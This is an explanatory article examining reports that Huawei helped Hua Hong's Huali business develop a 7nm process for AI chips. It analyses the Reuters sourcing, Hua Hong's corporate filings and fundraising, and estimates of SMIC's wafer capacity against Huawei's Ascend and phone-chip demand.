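# Huawei's work with Hua Hong on 7-nanometre AI chips

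## Huawei, its chipmakers and the terms used

On 16 March 2026 the news agency Reuters reported that Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, was preparing to make 7-nanometre (7nm) chips, which are suitable for artificial intelligence, at a plant in Shanghai. *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), the Reuters story as published by Dawn, cites three unnamed people as saying that the Chinese technology company Huawei had worked with Hua Hong on the process. Neither company has confirmed this.

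Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, the main Chinese alternative to those of the American company Nvidia. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, already made them and was the only company in the country able to make 7nm chips when the story appeared. Huawei's engineering work with Hua Hong could give it a second manufacturer.

### From a design to a packaged chip

Most companies that design advanced chips hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Each of a foundry's factories is called a fab. Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon, designs its AI chips and the Kirin processors in its phones. The designers of an AI chip decide how many arithmetic units to put on it, how fast those units run and how to keep them supplied with data. Epoch AI, a research group that compared Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026, attributes most of a chip's performance to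 these choices and to how densely the foundry can pack transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip.

The designers also have to draw the circuit for a particular foundry, because each foundry's process has its own sequence of manufacturing steps and its own rules for what a circuit may look like. When HiSilicon prepared to move work to SMIC from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, the world's largest foundry), it had to assign some of its engineers to design for SMIC, one person told Reuters in *Huawei chip unit said to be switching orders from TSMC to SMIC*, published by the South China Morning Post. A second foundry would therefore require design work from Huawei on top of any help it gives in the fab. Huawei would need to do less of this work if Hua Hong's process closely resembled SMIC's. *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, from the German technology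 site heise, calls that plausible but offers no evidence.

Tape-out is the step in which designers send a finished chip design to the foundry, which makes a first physical version for testing. A company that has taped out a chip is waiting for a prototype and can't sell the chip yet.

The foundry builds the chips on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. Its machines print a pattern on the wafer, etch it and add material, then repeat these steps for each layer until the wafer carries many copies of the same circuit. Saws then cut the wafer into separate pieces called dies. Foundries count their capacity in wafers per month. TSMC handles around 1.3 million a month across all its processes, according to heise. Two of Reuters' sources said Hua Hong's initial 7nm plan was for a few thousand a month.

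Yield is the share of dies that work. It depends heavily on die size, since a large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with an average density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* with no defects is e^(−*DA*), so yield drops exponentially as the die grows. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, holds two compute dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor for 2026, the Ascend 950, holds two of about 400 mm². If, for illustration, 30% of the larger dies worked, about 48% of the smaller ones would work at the same defect density, and each wafer would give about 60% more usable silicon. Epoch AI considers yield the likely reason for the smaller dies, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC and its less mature process.

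Packaging is the last step. A single die can be no larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power in one chip place several dies side by side. The 910C, for instance, joins two of the earlier Ascend 910B chips, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The packaging company mounts the dies next to the memory on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Thousands of short connections across the interposer carry data between the memory and compute dies far faster than a circuit board could.

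SJ Semiconductor, a company in the eastern Chinese city of Jiangyin, does part of Huawei's packaging work. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, published around the end of 2024, cites an executive who said HiSilicon had sent an "elite task force" there to improve packaging for its AI processors. Other sources put SJ's peak capacity at roughly a tenth of TSMC's. Neither Huawei nor SJ answered Nikkei's questions.

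Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C that found high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei has announced memory of its own design for the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the Chinese company CXMT to manufacture much of it. An Ascend chip needs a foundry, a memory maker and a packaging company, so a second foundry increases only the supply of compute dies.

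### Huawei and the three foundries

Huawei designs chips, but telecommunications equipment brought in over half of its revenue in 2023, and it also sells phones and cloud computing. By Nikkei Asia's count, it employed 207,000 people, more than half of them in research and development, on which it spent 164.7 billion yuan ($22.7 billion) in 2023. It introduced its Ascend line of AI chips in 2018. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia, which are far more powerful on average.

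The foundries differ greatly in size. The second-quarter 2026 revenues below come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The market shares come from Focus Taiwan's report on the same ranking, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

| Foundry | Revenue, Q2 2026 | World market share | Most advanced process in established production |
|---|---|---|---|
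| TSMC | $40.2 billion | 72.5% | 2nm |
| SMIC | $3.01 billion | 5.4% | 7nm class |
| Hua Hong Group | $1.27 billion | 2.3% | 22nm |

TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others, and AI orders have filled its most advanced lines. SMIC, based in Shanghai, is the world's third-largest foundry. Its revenue rose 20% in that quarter, and it has nearly caught up with Samsung's second-placed foundry business. Most of the growth that TrendForce describes had little to do with Ascend, because makers of computers and consumer electronics were buying ahead and a memory shortage raised demand for the simpler memory chips that SMIC makes.

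Hua Hong ranks sixth, and its ordinary business is very different from making AI processors. TrendForce attributes its recent sales to flash memory that stores small programs in devices and to chips that manage power supply. The group's name covers several companies, which press reports often treat as one. Hua Hong Semiconductor, renamed Hua Hong Grace in 2026, is the company listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai. In *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion*, Li (2026) calls this company China's second-largest contract chipmaker, while Reuters gives that rank to the whole group. Li reports record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a 147.1% rise in profit, and plans to expand in power-management chips and in silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data.

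The reported 7nm work belongs to another part of the group, Huali, which is Hua Hong's Shanghai business in logic chips, the kind that compute rather than store data. Huali is made up of more than one legal company. Its Fab 5 makes chips at 40 to 55nm. Fab 6, the most advanced of the group's seven fabs, makes them at 28 and 22nm according to the company's website, and Reuters' sources say the new process is there. Hua Hong's published list of processes leaves out the generations of manufacturing between 22nm and 7nm.

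### What "7nm" means

Although a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, "7nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not the length of anything on the chip. Smaller numbers mean later generations, in which the foundry fits more transistors into the same area, so designers can put more arithmetic units on a die or run the same number on less power.

A 2026 measurement shows how loosely chip processes are named. The research firm SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, which SMIC had made on its newest process, N+3. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports that the finest metal lines repeat every 32.5 nanometres. That spacing is tighter than on Intel's 18A, whose name suggests 1.8 nanometres, but SMIC's process fits 38% fewer transistors into the same area. Names and single dimensions therefore don't rank processes reliably,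 and transistor density is a better guide.

Epoch AI classes SMIC's N+3 as a 7nm process and puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about half the density of TSMC's N3P, the version of 3nm used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which reaches about 224 million. TSMC now has a more advanced 2nm process, which brought in its first revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and made up 3% of wafer sales that quarter, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its share rose to 8% the next quarter, as 黃 (2026) reported in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. TSMC is now three full generations beyond 7nm (5nm, 3nm and 2nm) and plans to start volume production of the next, A14, in 2028.

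The 7nm process is still in use, and it brought in 10% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 黃's figures. But an AI chip made on an older process has fewer transistors in each die, so the designer has to make up the difference with more silicon. This is one reason Huawei needs so many wafers.

Foundries outside China print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export restrictions bar it from selling them to China. SMIC instead makes its 7nm chips with ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, exposing a wafer several times where one EUV exposure might be enough.

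### How Huawei lost TSMC

Before 2020 TSMC made Huawei's best chips, and no other foundry could then make the latest Kirin processors. Analysts estimated that Huawei accounted for 13 to 15% of TSMC's sales by late 2019. Huawei did not choose SMIC for its quality. One source told Reuters, in a story published by the South China Morning Post, that Huawei saw SMIC as "just second-tier".

The United States placed Huawei on its Entity List in 2019. American companies need a licence to sell to anyone on that list. Washington argued that Beijing could use Huawei's network equipment to spy, and Huawei has repeatedly denied that its products pose a security threat. The listing hurt Huawei but left a large gap, because TSMC, as a Taiwanese company, could still make Huawei's chips.

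In May 2020, the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring foreign companies that use US chipmaking equipment to obtain a licence before supplying Huawei with chips made to Huawei's designs. The rule covered TSMC, whose fabs run partly on American machines. The department widened the rule in August. TSMC accepted no new orders from Huawei after the May announcement and ended its shipments in mid-September.

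According to one of Reuters' sources, HiSilicon began directing engineers towards SMIC's process in late 2019, months before the rule existed. The same person said that Huawei was moving resources to SMIC to speed up its help there. If that account is right, the help that Huawei reportedly gives Hua Hong has a precedent in its dealings with SMIC, though Huawei had a manufacturer in 2026, whereas in 2020 it was about to lose the one it used.

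After the cut-off, Huawei went from being the world's largest smartphone seller to falling out of the top five. It made a comeback only in 2023, with a 7nm phone processor from SMIC. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found compute dies from TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910C, years after the cut-off. Nikkei Asia reported that in October 2024 TSMC halted shipments to at least two chip-design customers it suspected of trying to get round the US rules on Huawei. By then Huawei had built up a stock of foreign-made wafers, which it used heavily for its 2025 chips. In Epoch AI's model, that stock runs out in 2026, leaving SMIC as the main source of compute dies for the Ascend line.

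## What was reported about Huawei and Hua Hong, and what company filings show

Nearly all the public evidence that Huawei is working with Hua Hong on 7nm chips comes from two Reuters stories, and neither names a source for the collaboration. In its 16 March 2026 story, Reuters cited a different number of people for each claim.

| Claim | Unnamed people cited |
|---|---|
| Hua Hong Group has developed technology that can make AI chips, and Huali is preparing a 7nm process in Shanghai | Four |
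| Huawei has collaborated with Hua Hong on the 7nm technology | Three |
| Huali plans a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and more later | Two |
| Biren, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, is using the 7nm line for a tape-out | One |
| Research began at Fab 6 in 2025 with support from Chinese toolmakers, including the Huawei-backed company SiCarrier | One "separate source" |

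Reuters's four sources are a fair basis for believing that the 7nm work exists, but a weaker one than the number suggests. Reuters describes them only as familiar with the matter, so readers can't tell whether they work for different organisations or whether some of them heard of the project from the same person. Fewer sources gave the details that matter most for Huawei's supply. Two gave the planned capacity, and only one named a company that was having a chip made there.

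Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had achieved the process, how efficient the manufacturing was or which major equipment suppliers had taken part. Without a yield figure, nobody can calculate how many working chips a few thousand wafers would produce. The separate source said SiCarrier tested its machines at a facility in Shenzhen in 2025, but a fab needs many kinds of machine, and it remains unclear whose machines print the 7nm patterns. ASML told Reuters that it doesn't comment on deliveries.

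The story's opening also makes the work sound more complete than its details do. It says Hua Hong developed the technology, but the sources said Huali was still preparing the process and hoped to have capacity by the end of the year. The heise headline, which says the chipmaker is starting 7nm production, claims more than any of these sources did in March.

### Development work and orders for chips

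In March, Reuters' sources said Huawei was collaborating on the technology, but did not say that it had ordered chips from Hua Hong or intended to. Six weeks later, on 28 April, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that Huawei was planning to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. Her story was about US letters restricting shipments of chipmaking tools to two Hua Hong plants.

Freifeld attributed the plan to an unspecified number of "other sources", separate from the two people who had told her about the letters. Fanny Potkin, who wrote the March story, contributed reporting to this one. The two stories may share sources, so the second should not count as independent confirmation of the first.

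Huawei could help Hua Hong develop the process without becoming a large customer. Its engineers might help choose equipment, adjust the manufacturing steps or find out why test chips fail. To have Hua Hong make Ascend chips, Huawei would have to adapt a design to the new process, tape it out and order wafers. Neither story reports that Huawei has done any of these three things.

Biren's chip was the only one that Reuters' sources placed on the production line. The US put Biren on a trade blacklist in 2023, and the company lost access to TSMC shortly afterwards, so it needs a Chinese foundry. If the single source for this is right, at least two customers, Huawei and Biren, would have to share a few thousand wafers a month.

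Freifeld also does not say which Ascend chip would move, how many wafers Huawei wants or when it expects them. Moving production would give Huawei more chips only if it also kept the SMIC wafers that the move freed.

### Which Hua Hong company is which

Reuters calls the business preparing the 7nm process Huali Microelectronics, which follows the group's own habit of using one name for two companies. Hua Hong Group's 2019 social responsibility report, *2019年度社会责任报告*, used "Shanghai Huali" for both Shanghai Huali Microelectronics and Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing, which together had two 300 mm fabs. Huali Microelectronics' website still describes Fab 6.

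Legally, however, Huali Integrated Circuit stopped being a subsidiary of Huali Microelectronics in August 2025, according to 国泰海通 (2026), the securities firm that advised the listed company on buying Huali Microelectronics. Huali Microelectronics' shareholders had voted on 26 June 2025 to split the company. It kept its name and its own factory business, while its shareholdings in other firms went to a newly formed company, together with the related staff, assets and debts. The split left Huali Microelectronics with no subsidiaries.

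The Shanghai Stock Exchange asked Hua Hong Semiconductor, the listed company, whether Hua Hong Group would still control other foundries that competed with it after the purchase. In its May 2026 reply, *华虹半导体有限公司关于发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易申请的审核问询函回复* (华虹公司, 2026), the company said that the group divides the work at 40nm.

| Company | Processes | Fabs | Place in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong Grace, the listed company | 40nm and above | 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 | Controlled by the group through a holding company |
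| Shanghai Huali Microelectronics | 65/55nm and 40nm | 5 | Subsidiary of the listed company since 2026 |
| "Company A" and its subsidiaries | Below 40nm | Very probably 6 | Under the group, outside the listed company |

Huali Microelectronics, part of the Hua Hong group, can process 38,000 wafers a month, and in 2025 it ran slightly above that capacity. It makes image sensors, radio chips, display drivers, microcontrollers and flash memory. TrendForce (2025), relaying Chinese reports, described Huali's Fab 5 as an 8-inch plant with processes down to 28nm, but company filings describe a 12-inch (300 mm) plant with processes down to only 40nm.

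The listed company does not name Company A and describes its business only as "related to integrated circuits". Its list of group companies identifies two other foundries, Huali Integrated Circuit and an unnamed "Company B". But the company also says that Company A and its subsidiaries are the only foundries that will remain outside the listed company. Both statements can be true only if Huali Integrated Circuit and Company B are subsidiaries of Company A. The firm created by the 2025 split took over Huali Microelectronics' shareholdings, so we can infer that it is probably Company A.

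### Who owns Fab 6

Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing almost certainly owns Fab 6, though the evidence is indirect. Huali consisted of two companies with two fabs, and Huali Microelectronics owns Fab 5. When the listed company first announced the purchase in August 2025, it described its target as the assets of Fab 5, which Huali was separating from its other assets, according to uSMART's *明起停牌!1300億芯片巨頭大動作,擬購買華力微控股權* (2025).

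That leaves Fab 6 for Huali Integrated Circuit. A footnote in the group's 2019 report supports this. It attributes the group's unusually high environmental spending in 2018 to costs during Huali Integrated Circuit's construction period, so the company was building a plant at the time. Fab 6's published processes, 28nm and 22nm, also fall on Company A's side of the 40nm line.

It is less certain who owns the 7nm machines inside the building. The listed company gives Company B the same business description as Huali Integrated Circuit, so Company B may own a plant or equipment of its own. That plant could be Fab 8a, the other plant the US letters covered, though no published source links Fab 8a to Company B. Fab 8a does not appear on Hua Hong's website, and Freifeld's sources believed it was under construction.

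The listed company's reply to the exchange does not show whether the 7nm work exists. "Below 40nm" includes 28nm, 22nm and 7nm. The company did not need to be more precise, because it only had to show that its sister companies did not make the same chips.

### Whether the listed company bought the 7nm line

The March story suggests a link between the 7nm process and the purchase of Huali Microelectronics. Reuters wrote that the development "followed" a December 2025 announcement that the listed company planned to buy a controlling stake in Huali. The listed company's shares rose 12% on the day the story appeared.

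The order of events does not fit this reading. The listed company published the detailed terms on the evening of 31 December 2025, and Reuters' source dates the start of the 7nm research to 2025, so the research almost certainly came first. The purchase also has an older, more routine cause. When the listed company was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai in 2023, the group had to deal with the overlap between its foundries. 中国证券报 (2023) printed the group's promises to avoid competition, and uSMART reported that the group promised to bring Huali Microelectronics into the listed company within three years of the listing. The deal that followed removed the overlap at 65/55nm and 40nm.

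Huali Microelectronics' accounts also don't look like those of a company building a 7nm line. Its machines had cost 14.0 billion yuan, but their book value at the end of 2025 was 1.4 billion. New 7nm equipment would still have most of its book value. The company spent 245 million yuan (about $36 million) on research in 2025, a quarter less than the year before, and more than half of that went to high-voltage processes for display chips.

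Huali Microelectronics also could not easily turn Fab 5 into an advanced plant. Hua Hong Semiconductor (华虹公司) told the exchange that a foundry sets a fab's process generation when it builds the fab, and that going below 40nm requires simultaneous advances in deposition, etching and lithography. The company had a reason to stress the difference, because it was arguing that it did not compete with its sister firms. Its argument is also some evidence against 7nm production in Fab 6, unless Hua Hong has installed a lot of new equipment there.

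The purchase therefore brought Fab 5 into the listed company, but not the 7nm line. A subsidiary of the listed company owned 2.5% of Huali Microelectronics before the split, and shareholders received the same proportions of the new company. If the new company is Company A and the subsidiary has kept its stake, the listed company has a 2.5% interest in the business reportedly developing the 7nm process.

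Investors who bought the shares on 16 March may have overlooked this structure or expected the group to move its advanced business into the listed company one day. The price rise shows that investors took the report seriously, but it is not evidence that the report is true.

### Whether the 7.56 billion yuan pays for 7nm

Alongside the purchase, the listed company raised money from investors, which Reuters described as funding for technological upgrades and research at the foundry. Readers could easily assume from this description that the money pays for the 7nm process.

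The deal had two parts, a purchase and a fundraising. The listed company bought 97.5% of Huali Microelectronics entirely with new shares, which it valued at 8.27 billion yuan. China's securities regulator approved both parts in July 2026, according to 证券时报's *芯片巨头，重磅收购获证监会批复！*. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* that the company had issued the shares for the purchase. 华虹宏力 (2026) reports in its December 2026 listing notice that it then sold 59,005,825 shares at 128.06 yuan each to raise funds, and that the clearing house registered them on 3 December. The sale raised 7.56 billion yuan, the most the regulator had allowed.

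Huali was supposed to have its first 7nm capacity by the end of the same month, so this money came too late to pay for the research that Reuters described in March or for most of the initial equipment.

The listed company's spending plan, which it explained to the exchange in May, contains no 7nm project either:

- 2.53 billion yuan is for a line that processes the back of image-sensor wafers, so that light reaches the sensor without passing through the wiring. Huali Microelectronics expects to finish it in 2027.
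- 0.77 billion yuan is for replacing and upgrading old machines on its existing line.
- 0.56 billion yuan is for developing and introducing a process for power-management chips.
- 3.70 billion yuan is for working capital, debt repayment and the advisers' fees.

About half the total therefore goes to upgrades and research, all for mature processes. The working capital is the vaguest item, but the company reserved it for itself and its wholly owned subsidiaries, which excludes Company A. The company also needs the money itself, since it expects to be 14.9 billion yuan short over the three years to 2028, partly because it plans to build another fab of its own.

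Some of the money will nevertheless reach Huali Integrated Circuit, the probable owner of Fab 6. It used to process the backs of image-sensor wafers for Huali Microelectronics, which now plans to buy some of the specialised machines from it. Those machines originally cost 559 million yuan, about 7% of the sum raised. Huali Integrated Circuit could spend the proceeds on 7nm equipment, but there is no evidence that it will. The acquisition itself gave the group no cash for such work, because the group received only shares, which it may not sell for 36 months.

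In April 2025, four months before the split, Hua Hong Group and two state-backed investment funds invested a much larger sum in Huali Microelectronics. 国泰海通 lists the shareholders' stakes, from which the amount can be estimated. The listed company's subsidiary had contributed 1.4 billion yuan of Huali's registered capital, the amount that shareholders formally commit, and did not take part in the new round. Its stake fell from 4.93% to 2.50%, which implies that Huali's registered capital rose from about 28 billion to about 56 billion yuan. After the split, Huali Microelectronics kept only 2.0 billion. Nearly all the rest must have gone to the new company, along with the shareholding in Huali Integrated Circuit.

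An increase of roughly 28 billion yuan, about $4 billion, is more than three times what the listed company raised in December 2026. It went to the part of the group linked to the 7nm work, in the year when that research reportedly began. This makes it a far more plausible source of money for the 7nm line than the listed company's fundraising, though the link is unproven. The investors relied on a 2023 valuation, so they may have planned the round before the 7nm research started, and the money could equally have paid for more 28nm capacity or another plant.

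### What the companies have said since

Huawei, Biren, SiCarrier, Hua Hong Group, Huali and the listed company did not respond to Reuters in March. In April, Huawei, Hua Hong and SMIC did not immediately respond to the report that Huawei planned to move production. Neither Huawei nor Hua Hong has since publicly confirmed or denied the reports.

The exchange had asked the listed company's adviser to look into any media reports that cast doubt on the purchase. In the company's reply in May, the adviser said there had been none since the shares stopped trading in August 2025. Reuters had mentioned the purchase in March but had not criticised it, so this answer does not amount to a denial of the 7nm report.

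Silence would be sensible for both companies whether or not the report is accurate. If it is accurate, confirming it could bring further US restrictions on Hua Hong's suppliers, and a false denial by Hua Hong's listed company could get that company into trouble with Chinese regulators. If it is wrong, Hua Hong might still see little to gain from correcting a story that made its technology look more advanced and raised its listed company's share price.

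## The case that SMIC alone cannot meet Huawei's needs

Reuters did not report why Huawei would want to help Hua Hong, and neither did TrendForce when it relayed the April news that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production there. Any explanation is therefore an inference from Huawei's situation. The most obvious one is that SMIC can't make enough 7nm chips for Huawei, and that even if it could, a company that has already lost one foundry would be unwise to depend on a single replacement.

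### How many 7nm wafers SMIC can make

Estimates of SMIC's 7nm capacity differ so widely that they support opposite conclusions about a shortage. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) gives the lowest, relaying what unnamed sources told Nikkei. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis give a much higher figure, which they consider conservative. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports SMIC's own target, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The most recent figure, from TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 column on a Chinese business site, is the weakest because the column gives no source for it.

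| Source | Wafers a month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, relayed by TrendForce | Fewer than 20,000 in February 2026 | All Chinese output at 7nm and 5nm levels |
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below |
| CSIS, relayed by Wccftech | 50,000 by the end of 2025 | SMIC's target for 7nm |
| TMTPost | 70,000 by the end of 2026 | SMIC's target for N+2, the 7nm process before N+3 |

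TrendForce's summary does not say that Nikkei's figure is monthly, but an annual figure that low would be hard to reconcile with Huawei's phone sales alone. SMIC is unlikely to have had capacity for 45,000 wafers a month in December if the whole country had capacity for fewer than 20,000 in February, unless the two sources were counting different things. Nikkei's sources may have counted finished wafers, and SemiAnalysis the number that the installed machines could process. A foundry that is expanding can have much more installed capacity than it uses.

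SMIC's results don't settle whether it can meet Huawei's needs alone. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that average covers all its fabs, most of which make older kinds of chip. Its growth since then is also weak evidence about 7nm, because the AI-related orders behind its record third quarter were for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026).

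### Phone chips and AI chips on the same lines

Huawei's AI chips need relatively few wafers. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, including 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two dies of about 400 mm². Roughly 140 such dies fit on a wafer. If 30 to 50% of the dies work, and a fifth of the assembled chips fail in packaging (Epoch AI's assumption for earlier Ascends), SMIC would have to process about 3,000 to 5,000 wafers a month for the 950s. Patel and colleagues allowed for more, up to 20,000 a month in their baseline forecast.

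Huawei's phones probably take more wafers than the Ascend 950. Epoch AI gives the size of one recent Kirin processor as 137 mm² and assumes, for illustration, that 70% of the dies work. A wafer would then yield about 320 processors, and every ten million phones made in a year would use about 2,600 wafers a month. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. If 40 million of them carried such a chip, they would take over 10,000 wafers a month, at least twice as many as the Ascend 950. The newest Kirin may need even more, because Huawei now stacks two layers of logic in it and both have to work.

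On Nikkei's capacity estimate, Huawei's phones and Ascend 950s would use about 13,000 to 15,000 of fewer than 20,000 wafers, leaving the rest for every other advanced chip in China. With the 60,000 wafers that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, SMIC would have more than 45,000 left for other chips.

Huawei could also free capacity at SMIC for AI chips by making fewer phone chips. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for it to make phone chips there, since Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still buy from TSMC. That argument is sensible for China but poor for Huawei, which can't go to TSMC and would lose phone sales with each wafer it took from Kirin. Its phone business recovered only when SMIC began to make its processors. In September 2025, according to the same analysis, SMIC was giving a relatively small part of its capacity to Ascend, because small phone dies made better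 business sense at its yields. A second foundry would let Huawei make more AI chips without making fewer phone chips.

Demand for wafers will also grow faster than the number of chips. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same process as the 950, and the 970 on one only about 20% denser. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies, more dies in each package or both. If the 960 contained twice as much silicon, the same 1.07 million chips would need 6,000 to 10,000 wafers a month. Lower yields on larger dies would raise that number.

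### Who else wants SMIC's wafers

Huawei has to share SMIC's lines with most of China's other AI chip designers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate limit on replacing Nvidia than the designers' skill. Cambricon is the best known of Huawei's rivals, and its chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. MetaX, Biren and Moore Threads design graphics processors for AI. Several of these companies once used foundries abroad. Biren lost access to TSMC, and according to the TMTPost column, Alibaba's chip business is moving work to SMIC from TSMC, and Baidu's is moving work there from Samsung.

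The column is the only source that divides SMIC's capacity among its customers, but the shares it gives are unreliable. It gives Huawei 15,000 wafers a month, or 43% of the N+2 line, under a five-year contract, and Cambricon 3,000 to 4,000, or 9 to 11%. Those percentages imply a line of about 35,000 wafers a month, half the 70,000 that the column gives elsewhere. It also gives Cambricon another 30,000 wafers a month on a different 7nm-class process in Beijing. That would be twice Huawei's allocation, yet the column estimates that Cambricon can make no more than 500,000 chips a year on its N+2 quota.

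The column's shipment figures are also unsourced, but they are more believable because its figure for Huawei, 812,000 AI chips in 2025, is close to independent estimates of Huawei's output. It reports that Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX together shipped 258,000, so these smaller designers took few wafers that year. Their orders become a threat to Huawei if they grow, or if officials want SMIC to keep several Chinese designers in business.

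The queue for SMIC's 7nm wafers is evidence of a shortage. If SMIC had tens of thousands of spare wafers a month, fifteen companies would have little reason to compete for them. Either the lower capacity estimates are more accurate, or defects leave SMIC with far fewer usable chips per wafer than assumed here. Either problem would give Huawei a reason to look for another foundry.

### The dies that TSMC made

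Huawei did not have to rely on SMIC for its earlier Ascend chips because it had a large supply of dies from TSMC. US rules barred TSMC from making them for Huawei, so the orders came through other companies. Epoch AI describes Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as a shell company through which Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers in 2024. The scheme came to light when the analysis firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die that reportedly matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo. Clarke reported in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

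TSMC responded to the later teardown of the Ascend 910C, according to Notebookcheck, by saying that the chip contained the same die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024. TSMC also said that it had made and sold none since, which meant that the stock of these dies could only shrink.

It is uncertain how many Ascend dies Huawei got from TSMC. US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Together, the chips shipped in those two years contain about 2 million dies.

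If CSIS's figure is close to the true total, TSMC's dies could have gone into nearly every Ascend that Huawei shipped in those two years, leaving few in stock. If the total was 2.9 million, Huawei would have entered 2026 with at least 900,000 left, enough for 450,000 more 910Cs before packaging losses. SMIC made some of the earlier dies, which would have made the TSMC stock last longer. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026, which fits Epoch AI's model. Notebookcheck gives a similar date but also repeats the 653,000 figure, so it probably drew on the same estimate.

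The effect on SMIC of Huawei losing its stock of TSMC dies depends on which chip Huawei makes next. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 430,000 Ascend 910Cs. At a yield of 20 to 30%, SMIC would need about 4,000 to 6,000 wafers a month to make that many in a year without TSMC's dies, roughly as many as for all the Ascend 950s. If Huawei made 430,000 more 950s instead, SMIC would need only 1,000 to 2,000 wafers a month because the dies are smaller, so Huawei's change of design has already reduced the effect of losing the stock.

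TSMC may still be making chips for Huawei that SMIC would otherwise have to make. Patel and colleagues believe that it makes Huawei's data-centre processors and the switches that link Ascends together, again through shell companies. According to the TMTPost column, however, SMIC makes all of Huawei's processors. If Patel and colleagues are right, better US enforcement would send more of Huawei's orders to SMIC, and Huawei has good reason to plan for that.

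### Huawei's targets and demand in China

Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice its 2025 output, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI's own estimate is also 1.5 million, but it is not fully independent of Huawei's figure, because half of it is the 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips that Huawei reportedly plans to ship.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told its annual conference in September 2026 that the company had too little production capacity for the home market and was not yet planning a full-scale move abroad, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), a Ukrainian trade magazine's account of a Reuters story. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, took the same message from the conference.

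This is the best evidence for the shortage, since Huawei has little to gain from telling customers they will have to wait. But in the reported remarks, Xu doesn't say what is scarce. An Ascend also needs memory and packaging, and SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI think memory limits Huawei's output more than SMIC does. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei could find memory for.

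Customers have few good alternatives. By March 2026, the US had eased its controls to let Nvidia sell its second-most-powerful AI chips to China, but Reuters noted that Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. In August, Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) that Nvidia's H200 remained in short supply in China and that domestic chips could not fully replace it. The 910C may have sold out because demand was high, or because Huawei was running out of foreign parts for it.

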